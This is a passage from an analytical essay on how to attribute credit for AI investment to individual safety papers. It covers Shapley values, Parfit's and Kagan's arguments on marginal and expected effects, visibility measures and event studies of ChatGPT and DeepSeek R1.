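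In the saturation example, the eleventh demonstration's Shapley value would be about $2.26 billion, an equal share of the new total, but publishing it would add $0.87 billion. A laboratory that used the Shapley value to decide whether to run a press campaign would overestimate the consequences by a factor of more than two and a half.

Several people in the discussion mentioned a compromise suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, which is to use Shapley values only while other people's decisions are still "live". If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice should complete it, because that produces 15 units and doing something else produces 10. The post's author accepted this but thought that large funders can seldom treat others' decisions as settled, because the others will adjust next year's budgets to what the funders do now. This is plausible for a few foundations that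 watch each other closely, but much less so for a safety laboratory and the world's AI investors, who are not trying to cooperate with it and mostly don't know that it exists.

### Parfit on shares and joint effects

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against what he called the "share-of-the-total" view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Carter, in *Dilemmas*, explains the view with two friends who save 100 lives together and take credit for 50 each, which is average attribution with equal weights.

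In Parfit's first counterexample to the share-of-the-total view, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. I am one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to help, and I could leave and save ten other people by myself. If I stay, my share is 25 lives, and if I leave, it is 10, so on the share-of-the-total view I should stay. But if I leave, the fifth person takes my place and 110 people survive instead of 100.

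The second counterexample, which *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* quotes in its defence of marginal attribution, removes the fifth person. Now all four of us are needed to save the hundred people, and I could save fifty people elsewhere instead. My share of the joint rescue is still 25, so by that measure I ought to leave, even though a hundred people would die and I would save only fifty. In both cases, asking what difference I make gives the right answer.

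A careless use of Shapley values would go wrong in the first case too, because four necessary rescuers also have Shapley values of 25 each. A careful user can avoid this by including the fifth rescuer and my chance to save the other ten. My Shapley value is then 28 if I leave and 26 if I stay. But this calculation requires a full description of what everyone else would do, and anyone who has that can already see that leaving saves 110 people and staying saves 100.

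Parfit was less comfortable with marginal effects when several people cause the same harm. If two men shoot me at the same moment, and either shot would have killed me, neither man makes a difference to whether I die. Parfit concluded that we must sometimes look at what people do together. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson describes the error Parfit had in mind, which is to think that only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong.

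Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he called very rough, Parfit (1988) says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to joint effects. He distinguishes what would be right if we knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. Only the second can guide our decisions. In that sense, the right act is the one with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of the goodness of each possible effect multiplied by its probability.

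He illustrated this with another group of miners, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one floodgate saves ten of them if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, even though we know it isn't the best choice, because saving nine lives is better than a one-in-two chance of saving ten.

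### Expected effects when there is a threshold

Parfit's later view suggests judging safety results by the effect their authors could have expected before publication. Suppose that five equally visible results each have an independent probability of 0.5 of appearing in a given year, and that investors put in $10 billion if at least three appear.

One result makes the difference only if exactly two of the other four appear. Six of the 16 equally likely combinations of those four contain exactly two results, so the probability is 0.375. The expected marginal effect of releasing the result is therefore $3.75 billion. If all five then appear, removing any one still leaves four, so its realised marginal effect is $0.

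Both numbers are correct. A team that decided to publish took a 37.5 per cent chance of triggering $10 billion of investment, and later turned out to have made no difference. A reviewer who sees only the second number would wrongly conclude that publishing had carried no risk.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same kind of calculation to defend consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. When he buys a chicken, he almost certainly doesn't change the shop's next order, but some purchases must trigger a larger one. If every hundredth purchase leads the shop to order another hundred chickens, each purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a hundred chickens to suffer, so its expected effect is the suffering of one chicken. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) summarizes the argument as 1/N × N = 1, for any N.

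Kagan rejects the simpler solution of giving each of n people 1/n of the harm, which he calls "bookkeeping", because a person's share of what a group does doesn't show whether that person's own act had any effect. His calculation gives the same number as the average, but he gets it by estimating the difference one act makes rather than by dividing the total harm.

If Kagan's calculation worked everywhere, attribution would be much easier. A reviewer could use the average effect of safety publicity as the expected marginal effect of any one result, without knowing where investors' thresholds were.

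Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that Kagan's reasoning often fails. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the following month, 5,000 more than usual. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer should expect to cause about one more shirt to be printed. But she knows that sales never come close to 18,000, so her chance of triggering the larger print run is far smaller than 1 in 5,000, and her expected effect is almost zero.

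Budolfson says the error is to use 1/n as the probability of triggering the effect. The probability depends on how far the current total is likely to be from the nearest threshold, and people often know something about that. He thinks real supply chains have reliable buffers, such as meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects the size of their herds.

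The five safety results show how much difference such knowledge makes. Investors follow the same rule in every row of the table, and only the chance that each result appears changes.

| Probability that each result appears | Chance that exactly two of the other four appear | Expected marginal effect of one result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | $0.49bn |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | $3.75bn |
| 0.9 | 4.9% | $0.49bn |

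One more result is unlikely to matter when results are rare, because the year will probably end far below the threshold, or when they are common, because it will probably end above it anyway. The average can understate or overstate the expected marginal effect. If all five results appear, an equal share of the $10 billion is $2 billion, which is about half of the expected marginal effect in the middle row and about four times the effect in the last row.

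AI investment probably has buffers too. A large company that can't get enough chips or finished data centres may be unable to spend more this year, however enthusiastic its executives become. Delays of this kind led Microsoft to cut its expected spending for 2026. But small investors in young companies make many separate decisions at different times, so a little more interest may well persuade one of them. Kagan's calculation should fit them better than it fits the four largest spenders, who account for most of the money.

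*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that if buffers are large enough to make one person's choice pointless, they may also make a whole group's choice pointless when the group is too small to get through them. A safety laboratory therefore can't consistently say that buffers keep its own publicity from having any effect while blaming the dozen papers everyone else published that year, unless it can show that a dozen were enough to get through.

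Philosophers also disagree about whether every harm of this kind has a threshold. In another of Parfit's cases, quoted in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez 2014), each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current for a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, but no single torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Kagan believes that cases like this also contain hidden triggers. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* describes harms with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether one contribution played a part. Venkatesh notes in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that much of the recent literature is about whether an act can be so minor that it makes no expected difference.

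This problem is milder for money than for pain. An extra dollar of investment is real even if nobody notices it, while pain that nobody can feel may not be pain. But an investor's enthusiasm might still rise imperceptibly with each article she reads, and then it would be hard to say which article persuaded her to invest.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Someone deciding whether to publish, promote or fund one more result should use its expected marginal effect. That means estimating how many similar results are likely to appear, how close investors are to changing their plans, and how much of the effect would have come later anyway. The average effect of past results is a reasonable first guess only if they know nothing about these factors, and in a crowded field it usually overestimates the marginal effect.

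Funders who share the same aims and haven't yet decided what to fund should compare the total effects of different combinations of projects and choose the best combination. Afterwards, Shapley values can help them divide the credit or the cost. If the funders have different aims, each has to predict what the others will do, and assuming that everyone will cooperate can be expensive.

A historian who asks whether a particular paper changed the course of AI investment is asking about its realised marginal effect. This effect may be zero for every paper in a group, even if the papers together clearly had one, but that is not a reason to reject the answer.

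The Shapley value is in principle the best way to divide responsibility for past effects, but a reviewer can rarely say what would have followed from each possible group of results. A visibility-weighted average is much easier to calculate, and its answer doesn't depend on how finely the reviewer divides up a paper's contributors. But it assumes that each unit of attention has the same effect on investment. That was untrue in the opening example, where the average assigned $5 billion to the viral result and the Shapley value assigned it $7.5 billion.

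If the score is meant to influence what researchers do next, the reviewer has a reason to prefer the expected marginal effect at the time of publication, even for a past result. The authors could have known that their paper had a substantial chance of being the third, although they could not have known that four other teams would publish in the same year.

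## Using visibility to estimate a result's share

The main reason to divide a shared attention effect by visibility rather than technical merit is that merit is a poor guide to a paper's effect on investment. A safety paper that only specialists read can't persuade investors, however good it is, while a weaker paper on the same subject may reach millions of people.

Visibility has four parts: how many people notice a result, who they are, what they conclude from it, and how many act on that conclusion. In an invented example, two papers of equal merit appear in the same year.

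| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 million people | 300 people |
| Audience | Newspaper readers | Managers of technology funds |
| Conclude that AI is a better investment than they had thought | 20,000 | 30 |
| Invest more as a result | 20 | 3 |
| Extra money from each investor | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Total extra investment | $400,000 | $30 million |

Paper A reaches more than 6,000 times as many people, but paper B attracts 75 times as much money. Some readers of either paper might decide AI is too dangerous to invest in, and a full account would need extra rows for them.

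In real audiences, too, few of the people who notice something act on it. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports on 11 life scientists with large followings who each tweeted about ten papers. The average tweet got 2,973 views and 18 clicks on the link to the paper. Follower counts did not predict views or clicks well. The account with the most followers, about 39,000 at the start, averaged 2 clicks per tweet, while one with about 10,000 averaged 54. The two accounts tweeted about different journals, so the subject may explain part of the gap.

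### What the usual measures count

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper and perhaps used it. They accumulate slowly, and nearly every paper in Branch and colleagues' experiment still had none after the first few months. They also don't measure attention from investors and executives, who seldom write papers. Some citations may be evidence of a technical externality rather than an attention effect.

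News coverage is more likely to reach people with money, but most papers get none. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019. Mainstream outlets covered 3.3 per cent of them, while Twitter users mentioned 27.5 per cent. Counting news stories also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page investigation.

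Social media counts include many more papers, but it is hard to tell who is posting. According to *TweetPap* (2021), nine of the ten Twitter accounts that posted the most papers from the preprint site arXiv were bots. Even human followers may be the wrong audience for a particular purpose. Branch and colleagues say that accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) found only 2,909 papers that had cited a tweet, and concluded that tweet counts do not seem useful for evaluating research. That conclusion is fair for scientific influence, but citations miss other effects, such as a fund manager acting on a tweet.

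Search interest includes people who look something up and never post about it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, describe earlier work that used search logs to predict official flu figures and box office revenue, so searches can sometimes track what people go on to do. They add that critics later challenged some of the more dramatic claims. A rise in searches for "AI deception" is hard to attribute to one safety paper, because the searches could come from students, investors or worried parents, and any of a dozen results might have prompted them. Searches for the paper's own title are easier to interpret, but they leave out everyone who read a news story about it and didn't look further.

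### Does exposure cause more attention?

Papers that get publicity usually get more citations. In *The Patterns and Impact of Social Media Exposure of Journal Publications*, gastroenterology articles that journals had tweeted averaged 36.9 citations, compared with 27.4 for the rest. But journals may choose their best articles to tweet, and those would have been cited more anyway.

A newspaper strike gave the sociologist David Phillips a way to separate these explanations. According to his university (UCSD, 1991), he and his collaborators compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered in 1979 with similar articles from the same issues that it had not. The covered articles received 73 per cent more citations in the first year and stayed ahead in each of the ten years the researchers checked.

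During a strike from August to November 1978, the *Times* had produced a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies to the public. It still chose medical articles to cover, but almost nobody could read the coverage. If the *Times* were just good at picking important research, the articles it chose during the strike should also have been cited more. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (2021) reports that they received no more citations than the comparison group, which suggests that publicity did cause the later gap. The design is clever, but three months of one newspaper's choices is a small sample, which can easily hide a real difference.

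Coverage may also have worked as an endorsement. *RESEARCH ON REPORTING*, a column by the National Association of Science Writers, suggested that scientists assume research covered in the *Times* is more important, even in their own specialities. If so, coverage that reached the same number of readers through an obscure website would have had a smaller effect.

In one case from astronomy, visibility involved less endorsement. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* describes research on a daily mailing of new astrophysics preprints, in which papers near the top of the list received more citations. Some authors may have timed their submissions to get a high position, but papers that landed there by luck were also cited more.

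Randomised trials are better evidence because researchers choose which papers to promote at random. Branch and colleagues repeatedly picked five recent articles at random from a journal, tweeted one and did not tweet the other four. They also summarise four earlier trials, and *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports another.

| Journals and number of articles | Promotion | Citations of promoted articles compared with the others |
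|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health*, 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years; not significant |
| European cardiology journals, 694 | Twitter, with 24 hours of free access | 12% more; not significant in a reanalysis |
| Cardiothoracic surgery, four promoted a day | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rose by 3.1 against 0.7 in a year; a reanalysis found no benefit |
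| *Cephalalgia*, 48 | Press releases, graphics, news and social media | 11–19% more after two years; the 11% figure was not significant |
| *Acta Neurochirurgica*, 177 | One post by the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years; not significant |
| Eleven life-science journals, 550 | One tweet by a scientist with a large following | 7–12% more after three years; not significant |

A few tweets therefore do little for citations, at least in medicine and biology, though the effect may not be zero. Branch and colleagues had 110 tweeted articles, and calculate that they would have needed at least 330 to detect a 12 per cent increase in citations and 770 to detect a 7 per cent increase.

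The tweets did attract other kinds of attention. In the five journals with daily figures, people downloaded tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others on the first day and 2.6 times as often on the second. Three years later, the tweeted articles had an average of 24.0 tweets each, compared with 11.7 for the others. Only one of the extra tweets per article came from the experiment.

In the *Cephalalgia* trial, which comes closest to a press campaign, promoted articles had an average Altmetric score (a combined measure of news, blog and social media attention) of 55.6, compared with 8.1 for unpromoted articles. A reviewer who divided credit by that score would give a promoted article almost seven times the share of an unpromoted one, even though the difference in citations was less than a fifth.

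AI researchers may respond more strongly, because they rely heavily on social media to find new papers. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who both post new machine learning research to large audiences on X. They matched each paper with one from the same venue and year that had a similar topic, number of authors and level of author prominence. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For the papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12.

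These influencers did not choose papers at random, so Weissburg and colleagues also compared peer reviewers' scores where available. The scores of shared and matched papers did not differ significantly. They then used the scores to adjust for hidden differences between the papers, assuming that a post on X can't affect reviewers' scores. Before the adjustment, they estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points. The adjusted estimates were smaller but still clearly above zero.

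Hype could still bias the estimate, and Weissburg and colleagues list it among the things they couldn't observe. Reviewers score a paper's quality, and a paper can be more exciting than its match without being better. If AK is good at spotting exciting papers, some of the apparent effect of his posts comes from the papers themselves. Some reviewers may also have seen the posts before scoring, in which case adjusting for their scores would remove part of the real effect and make it look too small.

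For attention effects, public discussion is a more relevant outcome than citations. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* describes an experiment in which 48 mostly small outlets agreed to publish articles on chosen subjects at randomly assigned times. The articles led to 13,166 extra social media posts in the same broad policy area over a week. That is 62.7 per cent of one ordinary day's posts, or an average increase of about 9 per cent over the seven days. This is good evidence that coverage causes people to talk about a subject, but none of these experiments measured whether anyone invested in it.

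### Chance and cumulative advantage

If attention leads to more attention, a little early luck can decide which result becomes famous. Measuring how much luck matters would require running the same year several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a comparable experiment with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

The researchers recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In a second experiment, they also listed the songs in order of popularity.

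Seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. It also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were the hardest to predict.

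In a process called cumulative advantage, early success makes later success more likely, whether or not the item deserves it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, found this among AI agents that chose research papers to read. The agents saw the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and how many earlier agents had selected each one. Chupilkin gave some randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections. Later agents chose those papers 60 per cent of the time and the others 14.45 per cent of the time.

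All the agents used the same OpenAI model, and none had to spend hours reading the paper it chose, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in people. Here too, merit still influenced the choices. In a larger experiment without head starts, agents that could see earlier choices ranked the papers in almost the same order as agents that couldn't, but concentrated on fewer of them.

Better data would only partly solve the prediction problem. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread from detailed information about users and content, including how identical content had done before. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. An earlier study they describe predicted averages very accurately but explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. The best predictor in that study was how far the same account's earlier posts had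 spread. An experienced press office might therefore know how many people its campaigns reach on average and still have little idea how the next one will do.

The difference between expected and actual visibility matters when assigning blame. Suppose two teams release similar papers with similar press releases, and each paper has a 2 per cent chance of reaching 5 million people and otherwise reaches 2,000. Each paper's expected audience is about 102,000 people. If only one goes viral, a reviewer who uses actual visibility will hold its team responsible for 2,500 times as much attention as the other team, although both made the same decision and took the same risk.

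Authors can't blame a paper's reception entirely on bad luck, because they can change the odds. A team that commissions a video and gives it to an account whose posts often go viral should expect a larger audience than one that only uploads a PDF. Authors also have more to go on after publication, since Martin and colleagues point out that forecasts improve a great deal once the forecaster can see how popular something already is. If a paper is spreading on its second day and most people are misreading it, the authors can correct the mistake or accept more interviews, and it is reasonable to judge them on which they do.

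### Where visibility shares go wrong

In the opening example, paper A received 99.985 per cent of the attention. Splitting the $30.4 million in proportion to visibility would therefore assign nearly all of it to paper A, which drew in only 1.3 per cent of the money.

A reviewer could correct for this by giving more weight to readers who control more money, but to set the weights she would have to know how much each audience had invested because of each paper. Paper A drew in 20 cents per reader and paper B drew in $100,000, so each fund manager should count as much as 500,000 newspaper readers. A reviewer who already knew those amounts would not need visibility shares.

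Visibility shares can also get cause and effect backwards. Suppose that investment in AI is already rising, and newspapers respond by hiring more AI reporters. A safety paper that would have received two articles in a quiet year now receives forty. Its large share of the coverage makes it look like a major cause of a boom that began before it was published. Comparing dates can show that the paper didn't cause the earliest part of the rise, but its effect on investment after publication remains unclear.

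Some of that coverage may not have increased attention to AI. Yang and colleagues found that the number of papers covered in mainstream news stayed roughly flat while the number published each year grew rapidly, possibly because editors have limited room for science. If a story about a safety paper replaced another AI story, counting articles would overstate how much attention the paper added.

An institution's fame also distorts how visible its papers are. The world's top 50 universities produced 21.3 per cent of the papers in Yang and colleagues' data and received 31.3 per cent of the citations, but got 42.7 per cent of the mainstream coverage. A university's rank still strongly predicted coverage after the researchers controlled for a paper's citations and novelty. The study wasn't about AI companies, but journalists probably favour famous ones too. If a well-known laboratory and an unknown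 one publish the same finding, the well-known one will probably get more attention, and anyone estimating shares from visibility will attribute the whole difference to its paper.

A reviewer who is judging the finding would be mistaken to count the extra attention that the laboratory's name brings. She can count it if she is judging the laboratory's decision to announce the finding under its own name, because the extra attention is a foreseeable consequence of that decision.

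Visibility shares work best for results that resemble each other, such as ten demonstrations with the same message, from similar laboratories, covered by the same newspapers in the same few months. A reader of one demonstration then matters about as much as a reader of another, and the boom affects all ten alike.

### What a reviewer can record

A reviewer can record a paper's visibility in detail without converting it into a share of investment. She should count news stories, social media posts, searches and citations separately, with dates, because a combined score hides who was paying attention. She can also compare the counts with those for the same laboratory's other recent papers, which removes some of the influence of the laboratory's fame and of any wider boom.

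She can read a random sample of the coverage to find out what people concluded. Evidence that people acted on the result is harder to find. She can look for investors, students or officials who say it influenced a decision, but they may exaggerate its importance, and most people who act on a result will never mention it. She should also note how the authors promoted the paper and what audience they had reason to expect.

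Her entry for an invented paper might look like this:

| What she records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reach | 41 news articles in the first month; the median for the laboratory's last ten papers was 6 |
| Audience | 9 of the 41 articles appeared in the business press |
| Conclusion | Of 20 articles sampled, 13 stressed danger, 5 stressed how powerful AI had become, and 2 did neither |
| Action | One investment fund cited the paper in a letter to its clients |
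| Promotion | A press release and a video; the laboratory's earlier videos had each reached 10,000–60,000 people |
| Share of AI investment | Not estimated |

This paper got coverage in 35 more articles than is usual for the laboratory. If none of the laboratory's last ten papers had a video, this paper's video could account for many of the extra articles.

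## Testing for an effect in investment and hiring data

To learn whether a paper changed spending, and not just how many people noticed it, a reviewer needs data on investment or hiring after publication and an estimate of what those data would have looked like without the paper. Economists often get such an estimate from an event study, which compares outcomes just before and after a dated event. They can also use a synthetic control, which builds a comparison from cases the event did not affect.

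### How an event study works

With share prices, a researcher first works out how a company's shares usually move with the market, then measures how far they departed from that pattern around the event:

Abnormal return = actual return − (the shares' usual sensitivity to the market × the market's return)

Suppose a chip maker's shares usually rise 1.5 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. On the day a safety paper comes out, the market rises 1 per cent and the shares rise 4 per cent. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and expected rise, which is 2.5 per cent. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window.

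The 2.5 per cent is the paper's effect only if investors learned of the paper that day, reacted within the window, and had no other reason to treat this company differently from the rest of the market. The formula removes news that moves all shares, such as a change in interest rates, but it doesn't remove other news about AI. If the same laboratory launched a model that morning, the estimate combines the effects of both announcements. The estimate is too small if a draft leaked a week earlier or if fund managers take a month to read the paper, because some of the reaction then falls outside the window. A window long enough to include the fund managers' reaction would also include a month of other AI news.

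### ChatGPT and the choice of window

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Generative AI and Firm Values* to test whether ChatGPT raised the value of companies whose employees do work it could speed up. They had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks. They then calculated each US listed company's exposure to ChatGPT from its employees' occupations and sorted the companies into five groups by exposure.

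Between 30 November and 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed group gained 0.45 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed group, or about 5 per cent in total. Adjusting for five common influences on share prices reduced the daily gap to 0.35 points. The groups' returns did not differ significantly just before or just after those two weeks, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

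Eisfeldt and colleagues chose a two-week window as a compromise between giving investors time to think and keeping out other events. Their results also held with windows of one and three weeks. In the first version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that the gap had grown to over 9 per cent by the end of March 2023. Some of that growth may have been a delayed reaction to ChatGPT, but OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and exposed companies had already done unusually well in the days before. The researchers could not run the same test on GPT-4 because people had known for some time that it was coming.

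The 5 per cent is a difference between two groups of companies, so it would have been zero if ChatGPT had raised every company's shares equally. It reflects which companies investors expected to benefit from using AI, and it doesn't measure how much money went into developing AI. The test also can't separate the effect of the publicity around ChatGPT from the effect of the product itself.

Even this design would miss most smaller events. The published figures imply a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.13 points a day. A gap would have to be about 0.36 points a day, or 4 per cent over the two weeks, for the design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. ChatGPT's effect was large enough, but the design would usually miss a safety paper with a fifth of that effect.

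Whelan (2025), in conference slides on the study that were also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, advised the researchers to examine more events and to concede that the available data limit what anyone can robustly conclude. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) combined many model releases in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price followed weekly growth in AI use. Around releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies gained 1.7 per cent more over five days than the least exposed. After adjustment for common influences, the difference was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant.

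Borri and colleagues also found that exposed companies did better in weeks without a release. Their average lead was 0.60 per cent a week over the whole period and 0.34 per cent excluding release weeks. Investors seem to revise their view of AI gradually as well as on launch days, and an event study can't attribute the gradual change to any particular cause.

### The week between R1 and the market's reaction

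DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it very cheaply. Machine learning specialists noticed immediately, but according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), wider public attention did not peak until 27 January. That day, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17 per cent, wiping out roughly $600 billion in market value (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025).

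An event study that stopped two days after the release of DeepSeek's R1 would have missed the crash in chip shares. A reviewer can avoid this by starting the window when prices begin to move, but doing that for every paper would show an "effect" for most of them, because share prices are always moving. The link to R1 is believable mainly because market commentators at the time connected the fall to DeepSeek's claims about cost. If chip shares fell a week after a safety paper came out and no investor mentioned the paper, the reviewer would have little reason to attribute the fall to it.

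It is also unclear which event investors were reacting to. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) notes that prices moved after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated. The crash may therefore be the combined effect of the release and a week of publicity, not of the technical report alone.

Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that performed near the frontier but was not claimed to be unusually cheap. Investors reacted to K3 almost immediately.

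| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | – | −35.1% |

The two events look almost identical in the two broad indices. Individual companies' share prices suggest that R1 made investors doubt future demand for chips, while Kimi K3 made them worry about the model's Chinese rivals. But these are raw price changes, and Taboga does not treat them as effects of the models. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the falls can't even serve as upper limits on the models' effects,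 because other news could have hidden those effects as well as enlarged them.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, examined which companies gained from R1. The study window ran from 21 January, the first trading day after the release, to 28 January, when Google searches for DeepSeek peaked. US companies that had discussed generative AI in earlier earnings calls gained 1.2 per cent relative to those that had not, while AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6 per cent. A reviewer could therefore report that R1 raised or lowered the value of "AI companies", depending on which companies she counted.

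Zhao accepts that hype could explain these price changes, so also checked what companies did next. The companies that gained were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar models, and to use DeepSeek in code they published. This is useful evidence that more than excitement was involved, though using a free model is different from investing in developing new ones.

A fall in share prices is also a poor substitute for data on investment. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, and global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Investment might have grown even faster without R1, but we can't tell whether it would have from Nvidia's share price on one Monday.

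### Building a comparison from unaffected cases

To build a synthetic control, the researcher looks for a weighted mix of unaffected cases that closely tracked the affected case before the event. She then uses the mix to estimate what would have happened afterwards without the event.

Suppose that for several years, funding for AI start-ups moved like a mix of 60 per cent biotechnology funding and 40 per cent clean energy funding. (These numbers are also invented.) All three are indexed to 100 just before a safety paper comes out. A year later, AI funding is at 130, biotechnology at 110 and clean energy at 100. The mix is at 106, so the estimated effect is the difference between 130 and 106, or 24 points.

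This estimate assumes that the paper did not affect biotechnology or clean energy, and that AI funding would otherwise have kept moving with them. The first assumption fails if some of the new AI money came out of biotechnology, because the researcher then counts some of that money twice, once when it arrives in AI and again when it leaves biotechnology. If biotechnology would otherwise have reached 120, the mix would have been at 112 and the true effect would be 18 points.

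A chatbot released in the same month would cause a worse problem, because it would raise AI funding but not the mix, and the whole increase would look like the paper's effect. A leak would raise AI funding before the supposed start date and make the later increase look smaller. If investors react slowly, the researcher has to follow the comparison for longer, and the old relationship between the three industries becomes less likely to hold.

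In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, Dessaint (2025) suggested a simpler comparison with a country where ChatGPT was not available at launch. That might help measure the effect of using ChatGPT, but it would help much less in measuring the effect of attention, because investors there could still read about ChatGPT. For a safety paper on a public website, there may be no unaffected country to use as a comparison.

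### Start-up funding and researchers

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 94,789 young American start-ups in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*. They compared how start-ups changed after ChatGPT's release, depending on how much of their staff's work it could do. Those with more such work became 21 per cent more likely to receive venture capital.

Venture capital firms that had already invested heavily in exposed markets made 7 per cent more first investments than before, relative to other firms, but the average size fell by 12 per cent and the total value did not change significantly. Whether a reviewer finds an increase therefore depends on whether they count deals or dollars. As in the share price studies, these figures compare more and less exposed groups, so they do not measure how much ChatGPT added to investment overall.

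*AI as a Signal*, a student thesis by Cogliati (2025), finds that AI start-ups attracted more capital after ChatGPT's release, especially at later stages. Cogliati contrasts this with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which was much harder for investors to understand, and concludes that investors respond partly to how easily they can see a commercial use. If so, a vivid safety demonstration is more likely to affect funding than an important but technical safety paper.

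Researchers change fields more slowly than investors change their portfolios. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used 7.2 million computer science papers to track authors who moved between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. AI's share of computer science publications grew from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025.

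The increase followed the transformer paper, but many other things happened in those eight years, and AI had gained more researchers than it lost in every year since 1990. Lu and colleagues studied a smaller influence, a new rule at several major conferences that requires authors who submit more papers to review more. They wanted to know how the rule had affected the range of research topics, but decided they could not measure this from the data because the boom in language models came at the same time and would dominate any signal. They used a simulation instead. The effect of one safety paper would probably be even harder to detect.

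Hiring data have the same problem with delay. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a published index of AI hiring. The index's median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and did not rise until 2024. A check six months after ChatGPT's release would have found no increase, and by 2024 several newer models could also have contributed to the rise.

### Attention to existential risk in 2023

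All of these studies are about new AI models or products. There appears to be no published event study or synthetic control of a safety result. The closest is a forum study from late 2023, which tested whether attention to existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity) had drawn interest and resources away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

Attention to existential risk rose sharply that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced models, and a week later *Time* published Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for shutting down AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to warn about AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers and executives.

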